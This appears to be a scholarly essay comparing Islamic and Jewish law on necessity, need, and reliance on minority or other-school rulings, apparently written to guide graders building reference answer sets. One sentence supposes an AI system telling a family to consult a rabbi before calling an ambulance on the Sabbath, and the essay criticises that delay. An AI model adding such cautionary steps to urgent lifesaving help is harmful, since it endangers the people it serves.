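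The story is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ibn Hudhafa was resisting an enemy who wanted to humiliate his religion, much like the Companion who defied Musaylima. A traveller starving alone in a desert has no such reason to refuse. The argument from the nature of concessions applies to the traveller, but it works only if every concession is optional, which is the point in dispute. Most jurists require him to eat, so if a grader adopts their view, "you may eat, but it is better to abstain" is a wrong answer. Yet the Malaysian mufti's office ends its account of necessity by saying that abstaining from the prohibited act still has priority. That advice suits its opening example of words spoken under threat, but on the majority view it would be dangerous for a starving person.

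Jewish law also makes saving life a duty. The Talmud (Yoma 85b) records several rabbis' arguments that danger to life overrides the Sabbath, when Jewish law forbids many kinds of work. Rabbi Shimon ben Menasya reasoned that people should break one Sabbath for a person's sake so that he may keep many more. Samuel cited Leviticus 18:5, which speaks of commandments that a person shall "live by", and added that he should not die by them. Rava considered Samuel's proof the best because it alone covers cases where the danger is uncertain. The Shulhan Arukh makes breaking the Sabbath for a dangerously ill person a commandment, praises whoever acts quickly, and says that anyone who stops to ask permission is like one who sheds blood. An AI system that told a family to consult their rabbi before calling an ambulance on the Sabbath would be wrong under Jewish law.

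Muslim jurists permit what is normally forbidden only when the danger is at least very likely, while the rabbis permit it when the danger is merely possible. Both traditions forbid killing an innocent person to save oneself. Jewish law also requires a person to die rather than worship an idol or commit certain sexual offences (Sanhedrin 74a), whereas most Muslim jurists let a threatened person speak words of disbelief.

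### How far need can do the work of necessity

*Haja*, or need, ranks below necessity. A person whose need goes unmet will suffer hardship, but not destruction. Az-Zuḥaylī gives the example of a child's guardian, who must provide food, clothing and shelter even if he has to sell the child's land, because these are necessities. Educating the child is only a need.

Az-Zuḥaylī also distinguishes necessity from need by their legal effects. Necessity usually gives one person temporary permission to do something that a clear text forbids. Need usually produces a permanent exception to a general principle, and anyone may use it. One such exception is *salam*, a sale in which the buyer pays now for goods that do not yet exist. The general rule forbids selling such goods, but the Prophet allowed salam because farmers needed money before the harvest. A rich farmer may use it too. Salam therefore belongs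 in the base set, and a grader should accept it as lawful even when the questioner mentions no hardship.

It is harder to say whether need can also lift a clear prohibition, as article 32 seems to suggest. Al-Mutairi reads the maxim narrowly, taking "public" need to mean that of a whole community and "private" need to mean that of a group such as carpenters or physicians. On this reading, an individual's need does not count, since the law cannot change for every person's wants. Al-Shafi'i held that need never entitles anyone to take another's property. Az-Zuḥaylī is more permissive, accepting that some special needs fall under necessity and can then temporarily permit what a text forbids.

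Ibn al-Qayyim argued that need is enough to permit something if the law forbids it only because it may lead to a worse act. He used this argument to allow people to exchange gold jewellery for a heavier weight of unworked gold, which the rules on usury appear to forbid. People needed jewellery, and the extra gold paid for the craftsman's skill. Ibn Taymiyya made a similar argument about leases of land with fruit trees. Most jurists banned these leases because the tenant was in effect buying fruit that had not yet grown. Ibn Taymiyya replied that a few individuals could do without such leases but a whole community could not, and that the ban had led people to use legal tricks. Besides need, he cited reports about the Prophet and his Companions.

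Bank interest is the best-known modern test of these arguments. The Egyptian jurist Abd al-Razzaq al-Sanhuri accepted that bank interest is usury, which Islam forbids. He thought no need could excuse a lender who increases a debt each time the borrower fails to pay. He classed milder forms of interest as forbidden only because they lead to that practice, and concluded that need could permit them. He argued that banks in a capitalist economy have to gather savings and lend them out, so the need is general but would end if capitalism did.

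According to Al-Mutairi, the overwhelming majority of Muslim jurists reject this conclusion. Some argue that interest harms the economy because it can leave useful projects, such as irrigation, without funds when they earn less than the going rate. Others point out that a lawful alternative exists, since banks could become partners in a business and share its profits and losses. Al-Mutairi adds that the supposed need arose only because countries adopted a banking system that Islam does not recognise.

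The argument from partnership is the strongest objection to al-Sanhuri's view because it applies the same condition that governs every case of necessity, but it depends on facts that vary between borrowers. A borrower in Kuala Lumpur may have a choice of Islamic lenders, while a borrower in a small European town may have none. The Malaysian office that tells individuals to find an interest-free loan also reports that several scholars allow a government to borrow from the World Bank at interest if the country would otherwise be at the mercy of foreign creditors. A question about a loan therefore has to specify who is borrowing, what will happen without the money, and which other lenders are available. Even then, a grader has to decide whether al-Sanhuri's minority view belongs in the reference set.

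### One medicine, one change at a time

Suppose a Hanafi patient has a dangerous blood clot. His doctor prescribes five days of heparin, a blood thinner usually made from pig intestine, and no lawful drug will work for him. He has his own supply of heparin. Some jurists hold that processing can turn a forbidden substance into a new and lawful one, but this patient follows those who still regard heparin as pork. He asks, "May I take it?"

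Al-Mutairi cites the Hanafi jurist Ibn Abidin for the rule that the ban on unlawful medicine applies when nobody has shown that the medicine works, or when a lawful one is available. Neither is true here, so the patient may take the heparin for five days. Each row of the table changes only one fact in his story.

| What changes | Permissible answer |
|---|---|
| He is healthy and only fears that he might get a clot one day | "No" |
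| A synthetic drug would work equally well | "No, take the synthetic drug" |
| There is no evidence that heparin helps with his condition | "No" |
| He wants to go on for a month, although five days will cure him | "Yes, but only for five days" |
| The only doses belong to another patient, who will die without them | "No" |
| The only doses belong to a pharmacist who has plenty | "Yes, and pay for them" |
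| A synthetic drug arrives on the third day | "Yes until then, and afterwards take the synthetic drug" |
| The illness is uncomfortable but will do no serious harm | Usually "no", because this is need and a clear text forbids pork |

A pooled reference set would accept both "yes" and "no" in every row.

Any duty to take the heparin is less clear than a starving man's duty to eat. Food reliably ends starvation, but treatment can fail, so many classical jurists considered treatment optional. The more certain the cure, the closer the patient's case is to the starving man's. A grader who accepts "you may take it" should decide separately whether to accept "you may refuse it".

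The patient's school matters much more if the forbidden ingredient is wine. The Prophet is reported to have said that wine is "a disease" and not a medicine, and to have told people to use nothing unlawful in treatment. The Maliki and Hanbali schools therefore forbid intoxicating drink as medicine even in necessity, although some Malikis, such as al-Qurtubi, make an exception. The Shafi'i school forbids pure wine but allows it when mixed with a lawful medicine. Ibn Hazm, a medieval jurist outside the four schools, and the modern reformers Muhammad Abduh and Rashid Rida permitted wine as medicine in necessity. They read the Prophet's words as applying to ordinary conditions, and noted that he had let two Companions wear silk, which is normally forbidden to men, because they had an itch.

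Most jurists require a person choking on food to drink wine if he has nothing else to drink, though some say only that he may. The answer differs for wine taken as medicine, because wine will clear his throat but may not cure an illness. So an answer to "May I drink wine to save my life?" cannot be graded unless the question says what the danger is, even if the questioner names a school.

### Do modern jurists overuse the maxim?

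Iqbal (2017), in *The Doctrine of Necessity and its Application in Contemporary Financial Matters*, observes that scholars past and present have relied extensively on the maxim in their fatwas. Mohd Safian (2010), in *Necessity (darura) in Islamic Law*, examines whether the maxim could also justify a public policy, Malaysia's Harm Reduction Programme, which gives drug users clean needles and substitute drugs to slow the spread of HIV.

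Al-Mutairi worries that people who have little legal training, or who want to accommodate secular governments, invoke necessity to permit whatever modern life seems to require. He also criticises al-Zuhayli's well-known book on necessity for including many concessions that have causes other than necessity. The Western historian Joseph Schacht went further, regarding the principle itself as a device that let jurists come to terms with a corrupt age and with government regulations that contradicted religious theory. Critics of Islamic finance add that classical jurists applied the concept of need to individuals, while scholars now apply it to companies.

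In reply to Schacht, Al-Mutairi argues that the principle comes from the Quran and the Prophet's example, and that its conditions guard against tampering. As an early precedent, he cites the caliph Umar, who suspended the penalty for theft during a famine because so many thieves might have been starving. Al-Mutairi's reading of article 32 also answers part of the complaint about companies, since he reads the maxim as having always been about the needs of communities and trades. But a bank's wish to offer a competitive product is not necessarily a need of a community or a trade.

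This reply succeeds against Schacht's claim about origins, but the existence of strict conditions does not show that muftis apply them. A further problem is that the limits of necessity are clear for individuals but far more open to debate for societies, as noted by the historian Bernard Lewis, whom Al-Mutairi cites with approval. A starving man's permission ends when he finds lawful food, but jurists who permit bank interest because the economy needs it have no comparable point at which the permission must end.

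## When may a person in urgent need rely on a minority opinion in Jewish law?

In Jewish law, danger to life overrides the Sabbath, just as Islamic law lets a starving Muslim eat pork even though all jurists agree that it is normally forbidden. Jewish law does not usually lift an undisputed prohibition for less severe needs, such as those of a poor woman who has only one chicken to serve or a butcher about to lose the price of an ox. If sages disagreed about the act, however, a person in such need may sometimes follow an opinion that was not accepted as law. This situation is called *sha'at ha-dechak*, a time of pressing need. It differs from a temporary ruling, in which a court suspends a rule, because the person acts on an opinion that some sage held.

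Normally, nobody may act on a minority opinion, because Jewish law follows the majority. The permission to rely on one in times of need therefore depends on what legal force the opinion keeps after it has been outvoted.

### Why the Mishnah records opinions that lost

According to Mishnah Eduyot 1:5, individual opinions are recorded, even though the law follows the majority, so that a later court that prefers one can rely on it. The passage adds that a court may set aside another court's decision only if it is greater in both wisdom and number. Sefaria explains that a later court must normally be greater than the earlier one to change the law, but it can adopt a dissent that the earlier sages recorded without being greater. Bartenura, a fifteenth-century commentator whose notes accompany *Mishnayos Eduyos Perek 1 Mishnah 5*, reads the rule about greater courts as protecting a court that relied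 on the individual's opinion, so that only a greater court can reverse its ruling.

Rabbi Judah gives the opposite reason in Eduyot 1:6, that the sages recorded the lone opinion in order to dismiss it. If someone later claims to have received a tradition agreeing with it, others can tell him he heard a refuted opinion. Bartenura, in the notes to *Mishnayos Eduyos Perek 1 Mishnah 6*, adds that Rabbi Judah means an opinion that no court ever followed. Sefaria's *English Explanation of Mishnah Eduyot.1.6* concludes that later rabbis cannot rely on such opinions at all.

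The Tosefta, an early collection that parallels the Mishnah, attributes a different answer to Rabbi Judah. In the translation in Posen Library's *Tosefta on Biblical and Rabbinic Law*, an anonymous teacher says that the sages mention the lone view only to negate it, and Rabbi Judah replies that they mention it "so that if the times require it, they may rely on it."

These answers have very different consequences. Eduyot 1:5 lets a court change the law for everyone, even without an emergency. Rabbi Judah's answer in the Tosefta allows people to rely on the losing opinion only in emergencies, and his answer in the Mishnah leaves it with no practical use. Later commentators tended to combine the first two. Daniel Sperber, a rabbi and scholar who argues for lenient rulings in the Institute for Jewish Ideas and Ideals' *On How to Lean toward Leniency*, quotes two of them. Israel Lifschitz thought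 that Eduyot 1:5 was about times of need. Shelomoh ha-Adani wrote that in times of need even a lesser court can set aside the majority's opinion if a dissent was recorded, but that nobody can if there was none.

### The cases in the Talmud

The Talmud has a formula for this kind of reliance, in which one sage says that another "is worthy to rely upon" in pressing need. The best-known case (Shabbat 45a) concerns objects that people may not move on the Sabbath. Berkovits explains in *כללי הוראה ז. שעת הדחק וחומרות* that Rabbi Judah held that an object forbidden when the Sabbath begins stays forbidden until it ends, while Rabbi Shimon held that people may move it once the cause of the prohibition, such as a lamp's flame, is gone.

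Rav, a leading Babylonian sage, agreed with Rabbi Judah. In his time Zoroastrian priests banned fires on certain days, and Jews who had lit a Hanukkah lamp had to hide it from them quickly. People asked Rav whether they could move the lamp on the Sabbath, and he said yes. When two sages asked him whether that was the law, he answered that Rabbi Shimon was worthy to rely on in pressing need. Rashi, the medieval commentator, explains that the need was danger and that moving the lamp is otherwise forbidden. If the priests had threatened anyone's life, the duty to save life alone would have permitted moving the lamp, so Rav's appeal to Rabbi Shimon suggests a lesser danger.

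The second case (Niddah 9b, with a parallel at Eruvin 46a) concerns ritual purity. By rabbinic decree, a woman who discovers menstrual blood counts as impure for up to a day beforehand, which can make food she handled in that time impure. Rabbi Eliezer (Rabbi Elazar in the parallel) exempted any woman who had gone three cycles without bleeding, but most of his colleagues disagreed. Rabbi Judah the Patriarch, who edited the Mishnah, once ruled as Rabbi Eliezer did. He then "remembered" something but kept to his ruling, saying that Rabbi Eliezer was worthy to rely upon in pressing need. For a similar ruling discussed on the same page, the Talmud explains the need as either a famine or the loss of a large amount of food prepared in purity.

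According to the Talmud, the Patriarch had remembered that several sages opposed Rabbi Eliezer, when he had thought there was only one. The Talmud concludes that nobody had settled the law either way, because if the Patriarch had remembered that it was settled against Rabbi Eliezer, he could not have followed him even in need.

The need in a third case (Berakhot 9a) is much milder than danger or famine. Two rabbis got drunk at the wedding of Rabbi Joshua ben Levi's son and had not recited the evening Shema by dawn. Rabbi Shimon ben Yohai held that a person could still recite it between dawn and sunrise, and Rabbi Joshua let them rely on this opinion even though they had caused the problem themselves.

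### Which losing opinions remain available

The most important limit comes from the Talmud's reasoning in the second case. Even in need, a person may not rely on an opinion once the law has been formally decided against it. Rav's ruling about the lamp fits this limit if his agreement with Rabbi Judah was only his own judgement and not a formal decision. Later rabbis disagreed about whether a ruling in the Shulhan Arukh, Joseph Caro's code, counts as a formal decision. According to Berkovits, the Hazon Ish, a strict twentieth-century authority, thought that it does, so a person may not rely on an opinion that the code does not mention, even in need and with a large loss. Moses Feinstein, the leading American posek of the same century, replied that Caro reached his rulings by weighing earlier opinions, which is not the same as formally stating the law. Feinstein's view would therefore allow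 a person in need to rely on a medieval opinion that Caro left out.

Reliance on a minority opinion also depends on the number and stature of the scholars on each side. The Rashba, a medieval Spanish authority, allowed reliance on one scholar against many, or on a lesser scholar against a greater, only if a large financial loss was also at stake. Isserles adopted much of this in his gloss to Hoshen Mishpat 25:2. When the two sides are equal, a person follows the stricter view in biblical law and the more lenient view in rabbinic law, even without special need. A person in pressing need may follow a lesser scholar against a greater one only if they also face a large loss. Isserles then says to follow the majority against an individual "everywhere", but Berkovits understands the exception for need with large loss to cover lone opinions too. Joel Sirkis, a seventeenth-century commentator, inferred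 from the Rashba's wording that a large loss allows reliance on a lone scholar but never on a lesser one.

The sharpest dispute concerns biblical law. Sirkis understood the Rashba to allow reliance on a lone opinion in a large loss even when the prohibition comes from the Torah. Shabbetai ha-Kohen, a seventeenth-century authority known as the Shakh, attacked this reading in an essay that follows section 242 of the Yoreh De'ah part of Caro's code. He had three arguments:

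- The duty to follow the majority is itself biblical, so a financial loss cannot override it.
- Courts execute people and destroy property by majority vote, and a city condemned for idolatry loses everything. No loss could be greater, yet the majority still decides.
- The precedent does not support Sirkis. The Patriarch's ruling involved a rabbinic decree, and the parallel in Eruvin is explicitly about rabbinic law.

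The Shakh concluded that a large loss justifies relying on a minority opinion only in rabbinic matters. The sages made those rules, so they could also allow people to rely on an individual's opinion when the loss was large. Sperber lists the Shakh among those who extend this reliance to biblical law, but the essay argues the opposite.

Rabbis have not always kept to the Shakh's limit. An *agunah* is a woman whose husband has disappeared, so she can neither divorce him nor remarry. If he is alive, a second marriage would be adultery, which the Torah forbids. Avraham ha-Levi, an Egyptian rabbi whom Sperber quotes, wrote that if rabbis satisfied every earlier authority and followed the majority, no agunah would ever be free to remarry. He therefore relied on minority opinions. Sperber admits that the agunah is a somewhat special category, since leniency toward her is a rule in the Talmud itself.

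### How large is a large loss?

Large loss, *hefsed merubeh*, is much less serious than danger or famine, but so many leniencies depend on it that rabbis tried to define it. *Nahalat Shivah*, a seventeenth-century work, proposed that a loss is large if it exceeds a sixth of the property's value. *Har ha-Karmel*, in a reply that Berkovits includes, showed that this leads to absurd results. A man with goods worth six gold coins who lost slightly more than one could be lenient, while a man with goods worth six hundred who lost ninety-nine could not, because ninety-nine is just under a sixth. The reply argued that such a rule would make rabbinic law a laughing stock. It concluded that no fixed measure exists and that the posek must judge by the time and by what the loss means to the person who bears it.

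On this view, a posek or a grader can judge whether a loss is large only if the question includes some idea of the questioner's means as well as the amount, because a loss of two hundred dollars can be large for one questioner and trivial for another.

### Sperber's case for leniency

Sperber wants rabbis to use minority opinions more readily when people face severe loss of income, communal hardship or personal tragedy. Much of his argument is historical. Abraham Isaac Kook, an early twentieth-century chief rabbi, observed that colleagues did not object when rabbis relied on a rejected view to help a community in need. Joseph Colon, a fifteenth-century authority, wrote that the sages of the Talmud could not examine every dispute in depth and usually just followed the majority or the sharper scholar. If so, the rejection of an opinion is only weak evidence that it was wrong.

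Sperber also retells a story about Avraham-Abush, rabbi of Frankfurt in the eighteenth century. On the eve of a festival, slaughterers brought him a doubtful lung, and forbidding the meat would have cost a poor man a great deal. The other judges wanted to follow Isserles and forbid it. Avraham-Abush permitted it, saying that in the heavenly court he would rather argue with Isserles than with the slaughterer. Sperber explains that a rabbi who wrongly permits meat sins against God, for which the Day of Atonement can atone, while one who wrongly forbids it harms another person, for which the Day of Atonement does not automatically atone.

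The historical evidence shows that respected rabbis used rejected opinions, sometimes in very serious matters, but it does not rebut the Shakh's argument that majority rule is itself biblical law. The argument from atonement explains why a strict ruling is not automatically the safe one. Taken alone, however, it would justify leniency for the rich slaughterer as well as the poor one, because every strict ruling about food causes somebody a loss.

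### If the act is forbidden, how can need permit it?

Abraham finds all such rulings puzzling. Suppose a poor woman asks a rabbi whether a defect makes her chicken forbidden. If he thinks the law permits the chicken, he should permit it to everyone. If he thinks the law forbids it, her poverty should make no difference, because saving money doesn't justify eating forbidden meat. Yet rabbis permit such chickens to the poor, and in some of these cases the only apparent reason is that another authority was lenient. It is hard to see why that authority's opinion should matter to a rabbi who thinks it is wrong.

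One answer is that the law permitted the chicken all along. Isserles gave this answer in the introduction to his book *Torat Hatat*, to defend himself against the suspicion of being too lenient. He wrote that when he relaxed a rule because of a large loss, poverty or the honour of the Sabbath, he thought the act entirely permissible and believed that later authorities had forbidden it only as an added stringency. Judah Mintz, an earlier Italian rabbi, had said much the same. He added that a rabbi should tell the questioner the reason for the leniency, "because he is poor" or "because of the honour of the Sabbath", so that people do not wonder why he forbids on one day and permits on another.

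This answer removes the puzzle, since need now cancels only an extra precaution. The case of the drunken rabbis gives it some support, because the Talmud reports that others took Rabbi Joshua's ruling as proof that the law follows Rabbi Shimon. But it does not fit the case of the lamp, because the Talmud says that Rav agreed with Rabbi Judah, and Rashi says that the act was forbidden without the need. It also does not easily fit Maimonides's ruling that a person who recites the evening Shema after dawn has not fulfilled the duty at all, unless something like illness or drunkenness prevented him from reciting it earlier. The Mishnah Berurah, a later commentary on Caro's code, tries to reconcile Maimonides with Isserles by saying that the time lasts until sunrise under biblical law, but that the sages penalised people who delayed without an excuse. That may explain the Shema, but the Talmud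 mentions no penalty in the story of the lamp. Isserles's own gloss is also hard to square with his answer, because the lesser scholar's stature would not matter if the law already agreed with him.

#### Residual doubt

A second answer is that the minority opinion might be right. According to the Institute for Jewish Ideas and Ideals' *Pressures Faced by Posekim*, Jewish law regards minority opinions as possibly correct if nobody has proven them wrong, so people may rely on them in times of need. Sperber cites Ovadia Yosef's view that disputes between posekim always remain in doubt.

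The difficulty is that Jewish law already has rules for doubt: a person in doubt must be strict in biblical matters and may be lenient in rabbinic ones. If every minority opinion created an ordinary doubt, rich and poor alike could follow the lenient view in rabbinic law, and neither could in biblical law, so need would make no difference. Abraham also points out that a rabbi who has reached a conclusion is not in doubt. Rav, for example, had a view about the lamp and set it aside. Doubt can explain why a minority opinion deserves to stay on record, but not why need allows someone to rely on it.

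#### A range of legitimate opinions

Abraham therefore suggests that the rabbi is telling the woman, "This is my view, but you could have asked a rabbi who disagrees, and you may rely on him," rather than reversing himself. Abraham cites two later authorities in support. The Ketav Sofer allowed a person who considers a food forbidden to give it to someone who follows a lenient authority, even if the giver is certain that the authority is mistaken. Shlomo Zalman Auerbach wrote that when two qualified sages disagree about a rabbinic law, even the one who forbids should tell the questioner that in such cases people may follow the lenient view.

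Neither source depends on need, which is the argument's weak point. If both opinions are legitimate, a person with no need should also be able to choose the lenient one. Abraham replies that without a need, the rabbi has no dilemma to explain and can give his own answer. That makes need a reason for telling people about an opinion, whereas in the Talmud need makes the act permissible.

The suggestion also doesn't cover every case in the puzzle. In *Learning and Rulings*, a lecture series, Abraham limits it to disputes that no authoritative body has decided, such as those between medieval scholars. He concedes that this leaves the formula about Rabbi Shimon unexplained, and he tries to explain it in the next lecture, in *Study and Halachic Rulings*. Rabbi Shimon's own disciples followed him whether or not they were in need. Someone in need may count as his disciple for that one question, in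 which case the person is no longer in doubt and the rules for doubt do not apply. Abraham compares this to finding meat with a reliable kosher seal in a town where most butchers are not kosher. The finder ignores what most butchers sell, because that matters only when the meat's source is unknown.

A student in the lecture objected that the person is setting aside his doubt for convenience. Abraham answered that hardship differs from convenience, but admitted that he had no source for the idea. The comparison is also imperfect, because a kosher seal is evidence about the meat, while the woman's poverty is not evidence that Rabbi Shimon was right.

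#### A rule of decision with room for need

The remaining answer starts from the fact that Jewish law follows the majority in order to settle disputes, even though the majority did not prove Rabbi Eliezer wrong. If the full rule is to follow the majority except in pressing need, the rabbi who permits the chicken stays within the law by applying that exception.

This answer fits the Talmudic cases better than the others do. It explains why need matters, why an undisputed prohibition stays in force, and why a formal decision rules out relying on the minority opinion. It also has some textual support: Rabbi Judah says in the Tosefta that the sages kept lone opinions for times of need. The Shakh reasons similarly that the sages who made a rabbinic rule also allowed exceptions to it.

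In biblical law, the answer depends on whether the Torah commands people to follow the majority in every dispute. If it does, as the Shakh believed, the sages could not add an exception on financial grounds. Sperber cites two modern authorities who doubt that the command is so broad. Ovadia Yosef limited it to certain cases, excluding disputes between posekim, and Asher Weiss thought it unclear that the Torah requires following the majority at all. If they are right, the exception could extend to biblical prohibitions.

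Abraham also considers the possibility that acts are not always simply forbidden or permitted. A posek may weigh many considerations on each side and forbid an act once the balance against it passes a threshold. A dispute would then suggest that the case lies near the threshold, where a serious need could change the ruling. He does not develop the idea, which would need an account of how poverty can weigh against a prohibition.

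### What need adds, and what it cannot add

Suppose the woman's chicken has a defect that only rabbinic law forbids. Most authorities forbid the bird, one scholar of equal standing permits it, and Caro mentions both views, with no formal decision in the Talmud. On an ordinary day, the base set contains "You may not eat it." If she is poor and it is Friday afternoon, many authorities would add "You may rely on the lenient opinion." This widens the set because she may still follow the majority and go without, but it would now be wrong to tell her that she must throw the chicken away.

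Rabbis disagree about who should judge her need. Mintz expected the rabbi to judge it and to give poor and rich questioners different answers. Abraham regards this as dishonest, because the law is the same for everyone and only the woman knows how hard her situation is. He would give every questioner the same account of the opinions, explain what counts as pressing need, and let her decide. Mintz's practice of stating the reason partly answers this objection, because a rabbi who says "I permit it because you are poor" has not hidden the ordinary rule from her. Both men would consider a bare "yes" a poor answer, since she might think it also applies to next week's chicken.

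Some opinions stay out however great the need:

- *An opinion that nobody qualified ever held.* If all authorities forbid the chicken, need gives her no one to rely on. Only a stronger ground, such as danger to life, could help.
- *A plain mistake.* Abraham gives the example of conversion to Judaism without accepting the commandments. A law professor had told him that a responsum by David Zvi Hoffmann, a respected German rabbi, allowed it. Abraham considers this so clearly wrong that a posek should not offer it as an option, though a historian describing Jewish law would have to include it.
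- *An opinion that lost by formal decision.* The usual example is the school of Shammai, after the heavenly voice declared that the law follows the school of Hillel. Rabbi Tarfon once recited the Shema in the way the school of Shammai required, and the sages told him that he had deserved to come to harm, even though he was being stricter than the law demanded.

Abraham's idea of the temporary disciple conflicts with the last item. He suggests that a person in need could join the school of Shammai for a single question, which the Talmud's reasoning about Rabbi Eliezer rules out. If one rabbi has already told the woman that this chicken is forbidden, the ban on asking a second rabbi can also remove an opinion that would otherwise be available.

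The hardest cases for a grader are those where the authorities disagree about the limits themselves, because the reference set can then differ even when the woman's circumstances are the same. If the defect makes the chicken forbidden by biblical law, only a lone scholar permits it, and the loss would be large, then the lenient answer belongs in the reference set under Sirkis's reading of the Rashba but not under the Shakh's. If Caro never mentioned the lone scholar, the Hazon Ish would exclude that scholar's opinion even if the prohibition were only rabbinic.

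## When may a Muslim take an easier opinion from another scholar or school?

Muslim jurists also let people in need act on opinions that they would normally have to leave alone. Often these opinions have a better standing than the outvoted views of Jewish law. A Hanafi who turns to a Shafi'i ruling is turning to valid law, and the only doubt is whether he may follow it. He can reach an easier answer in three ways:

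- He acts on an opinion that his own school records but considers weak.
- He follows the Shafi'i ruling on one matter and remains a Hanafi in everything else.
- He looks up every question in all four schools and takes the easiest ruling each time.

Most jurists allow weak opinions in narrow circumstances, allow borrowing under conditions, and condemn collecting the easiest rulings.

### Weak opinions within a school

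The books of a school contain many opinions that the school does not endorse. Hanafi jurists ranked their books and authorities so that a mufti could find the sound position. Ibn Abidin (d. 1836), the leading Hanafi of Damascus, explained the ranking in a teaching poem, to which he added a commentary in 1827. *On reading two epistles of Muhammad Amin Ibn ‘Abidin of Damascus* quotes the verses on weak opinions in Norman Calder's translation. Nobody may act on a weak opinion or answer a questioner with one, except "one who acts under necessity" and a person renowned for skill and knowledge. Judges get no exception, because the state appoints them to apply the school's established rules, and a judgment based on a weak opinion has no force.

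One example in Ibn Abidin's commentary concerns the full bath that a man must take after emitting semen. Abu Yusuf, one of the founders of the school, held that he need not bathe if the semen leaves his body only after his desire has passed. The school considers this opinion weak, but a traveller or house guest may act on it if bathing would make people suspect him of misconduct. Fear of suspicion is far less serious than the starvation that would justify eating pork, but it is enough here because a jurist of the school had already permitted the omission, whereas no jurist permits pork in ordinary life.

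MuslimMatters (2023) cites three conditions from a Maliki work, *Nashr al-Bunud*. The opinion must not be too weak, it must be certain that a qualified jurist held it, and the person must be sure of his need. As in Jewish law, need does not make an act permissible if no qualified authority ever permitted it.

Ibn Abidin also held that a competent scholar may follow another imam's opinion in his own life but may not give it as a fatwa, because the questioner came to learn the Hanafi position. The Pakistani Hanafi jurist Muhammad Taqi Usmani, in *Issuing a Fatwa on the Ruling of Another Madhhab*, replies that the mufti may give it if he says whose opinion it is. He cites al-Qaffal, who used to ask questioners whether they wanted his own opinion or that of al-Shafi'i's school. By this standard, "You may do it" is a worse answer than "The Hanafi school forbids it, but in your situation you may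 follow al-Shafi'i, who permits it."

### Borrowing one ruling from another school

Usmani regards every school as an interpretation of God's law, and the duty to follow one school as a precaution jurists adopted to stop people from following their desires. He therefore allows a Hanafi mufti to answer from another school on three grounds. The first is need. The second is evidence, when a scholar who has mastered his school finds an authentic report of the Prophet's words that clearly contradicts its position. The third is a court judgment. Once a judge has decided a disputed matter, his decree settles it for the parties, and a mufti must uphold it even if his own school teaches otherwise. So c, the circumstances of the question, should include any existing court judgment.

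For borrowing because of need, Usmani sets five conditions:

1. The need is severe and real, not speculative.
2. The mufti has confirmed it by consulting other muftis and people with experience in the field.
3. He has checked the ruling carefully, preferably with scholars of the other school, because each school has technical terms that an outsider can misread.
4. The opinion is not one that the great majority of jurists have condemned.
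5. The questioner adopts the ruling with all the conditions that the other school attaches to it.

Hanafi jurists borrowed in this way long before modern times. They adopted the Shafi'i rule that a teacher may take a salary for teaching the Quran, and the Maliki rule that a buyer may return goods if the seller deceived him into paying far too much. These borrowings met a widespread need, so the salary ruling is now part of the base set, and a Hanafi teacher who asks about his salary today does not have to prove that he is poor.

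A person's reasons for borrowing a ruling matter more when his own school has not generally adopted it. Taqi al-Din al-Subki, a fourteenth-century Shafi'i, let a person follow another school if he found its view more correct, wanted to be more careful, or needed relief. He did not allow it without need, or as a habit of following one's whims. Borrowing out of caution can mean following a stricter rule, as when a Hanafi washes again after touching his wife because the Shafi'i school says that touching her broke his ablution.

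### Collecting the easiest rulings

Jurists call the third practice *tatabbu' al-rukhas*, the pursuit of concessions, meaning jurists' lenient opinions. Usmani quotes several early condemnations of it. Ahmad ibn Hanbal, the founder of the Hanbali school, called a man wicked if he followed the jurists of Kufa on *nabidh* (a drink of steeped fruit that can ferment), those of Medina on listening to music, and those of Mecca on temporary marriage, although each opinion came from respected jurists. Al-Awza'i, an eighth-century Syrian jurist, said that whoever adopts the rare opinions of scholars has left Islam.

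These quotations are weaker evidence against collecting easy rulings than they seem, because their examples are opinions that most jurists considered mistakes. They do not show that it is wrong to always choose the easiest *sound* ruling, and opponents need al-Shatibi's argument from desire to show that.

The historian Ahmed Fekry Ibrahim calls choosing rulings for their usefulness "pragmatic eclecticism". According to the publisher's summary in Ijtihadnet's *Pragmatism in Islamic Law*, early jurists opposed the practice almost unanimously, but social and institutional changes later led more jurists to accept it.

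The ban on collecting easier opinions concerns a person's habits, so a single question rarely shows whether it applies. Two Hanafis can ask for the same Shafi'i ruling, one because he is in difficulty this week and the other because he looks for an easier opinion whenever he dislikes a ruling. A scholar can answer them differently only if the second man mentions his habit.

### When a mixture satisfies nobody

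Even a person with a good reason to borrow can end up with *talfiq*, a combination of rulings from different schools. ARCE's *Ahmed Fekry Ibrahim*, a description of a research project, uses the word for taking any ruling from outside one's own school. Most jurists use it more narrowly, for a mixture within one matter that none of the schools involved would accept.

The standard example is ablution, the washing before prayer. Flowing blood breaks ablution in the Hanafi school but not in the Shafi'i school, while touching a woman breaks it only in the Shafi'i school. A man who touches his wife, cuts his finger and then prays can cite the Hanafi school on the touch and the Shafi'i school on the blood, but under either school's rules he has prayed without ablution.

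Usmani quotes a less obvious case from the Maliki jurist al-Qarafi. A Shafi'i asked al-Qarafi about praying after water had run over socks sewn with pig bristle. Al-Qarafi told him that the Maliki school considers the bristle pure, but that this would not help him because, as a Shafi'i, he wiped only part of his head in ablution, and Malik requires wiping the whole head. Malik would therefore reject the prayer because of the incomplete wiping, and al-Shafi'i would reject it because of the bristle.

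Rabbani (2010) writes in *Can a Hanafi Follow the Shafi'i Opinion on Joining Prayers When Traveling?* that Ibn Abidin and others report a consensus against such mixtures (talfiq). Usmani's survey makes that consensus doubtful. He agrees that most later jurists in the four schools forbade talfiq, but finds that the Hanafi Ibn Nujaym (d. 1563) permitted it. Ibn Nujaym justified a sale of endowed property by combining an opinion of Abu Yusuf with one of Abu Hanifa, the founder of the Hanafi school. Ibn Mulla Farrukh, a seventeenth-century Meccan Hanafi, wrote a treatise defending talfiq.

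Ibn Mulla Farrukh's main precedent was a story about Abu Yusuf, who bathed, led the Friday prayer, and then learned that a rat had been found in the well that supplied the bath. Abu Yusuf said that he would follow "our brothers, the people of Madinah", who held that a large enough quantity of water stays pure. Usmani objects that nobody knows who transmitted the story and that the rule about quantity belongs to al-Shafi'i, not Medina. Even if the story is true, it shows only that Abu Yusuf borrowed a ruling, since he may have bathed and prayed in a way that also satisfied the other school.

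Defenders of talfiq also point out that no early scholar forbade it. Usmani answers that none is known to have permitted it either, and sides with the ban because free mixing would let people follow their desires. That reason does not cover someone who mixes rulings by accident. A better reason for the ban is that each jurist would consider his prayer invalid, so he has none to rely on. But if a layperson's only duty is to follow a qualified scholar, as al-Nawawi held, he has done so at every step.

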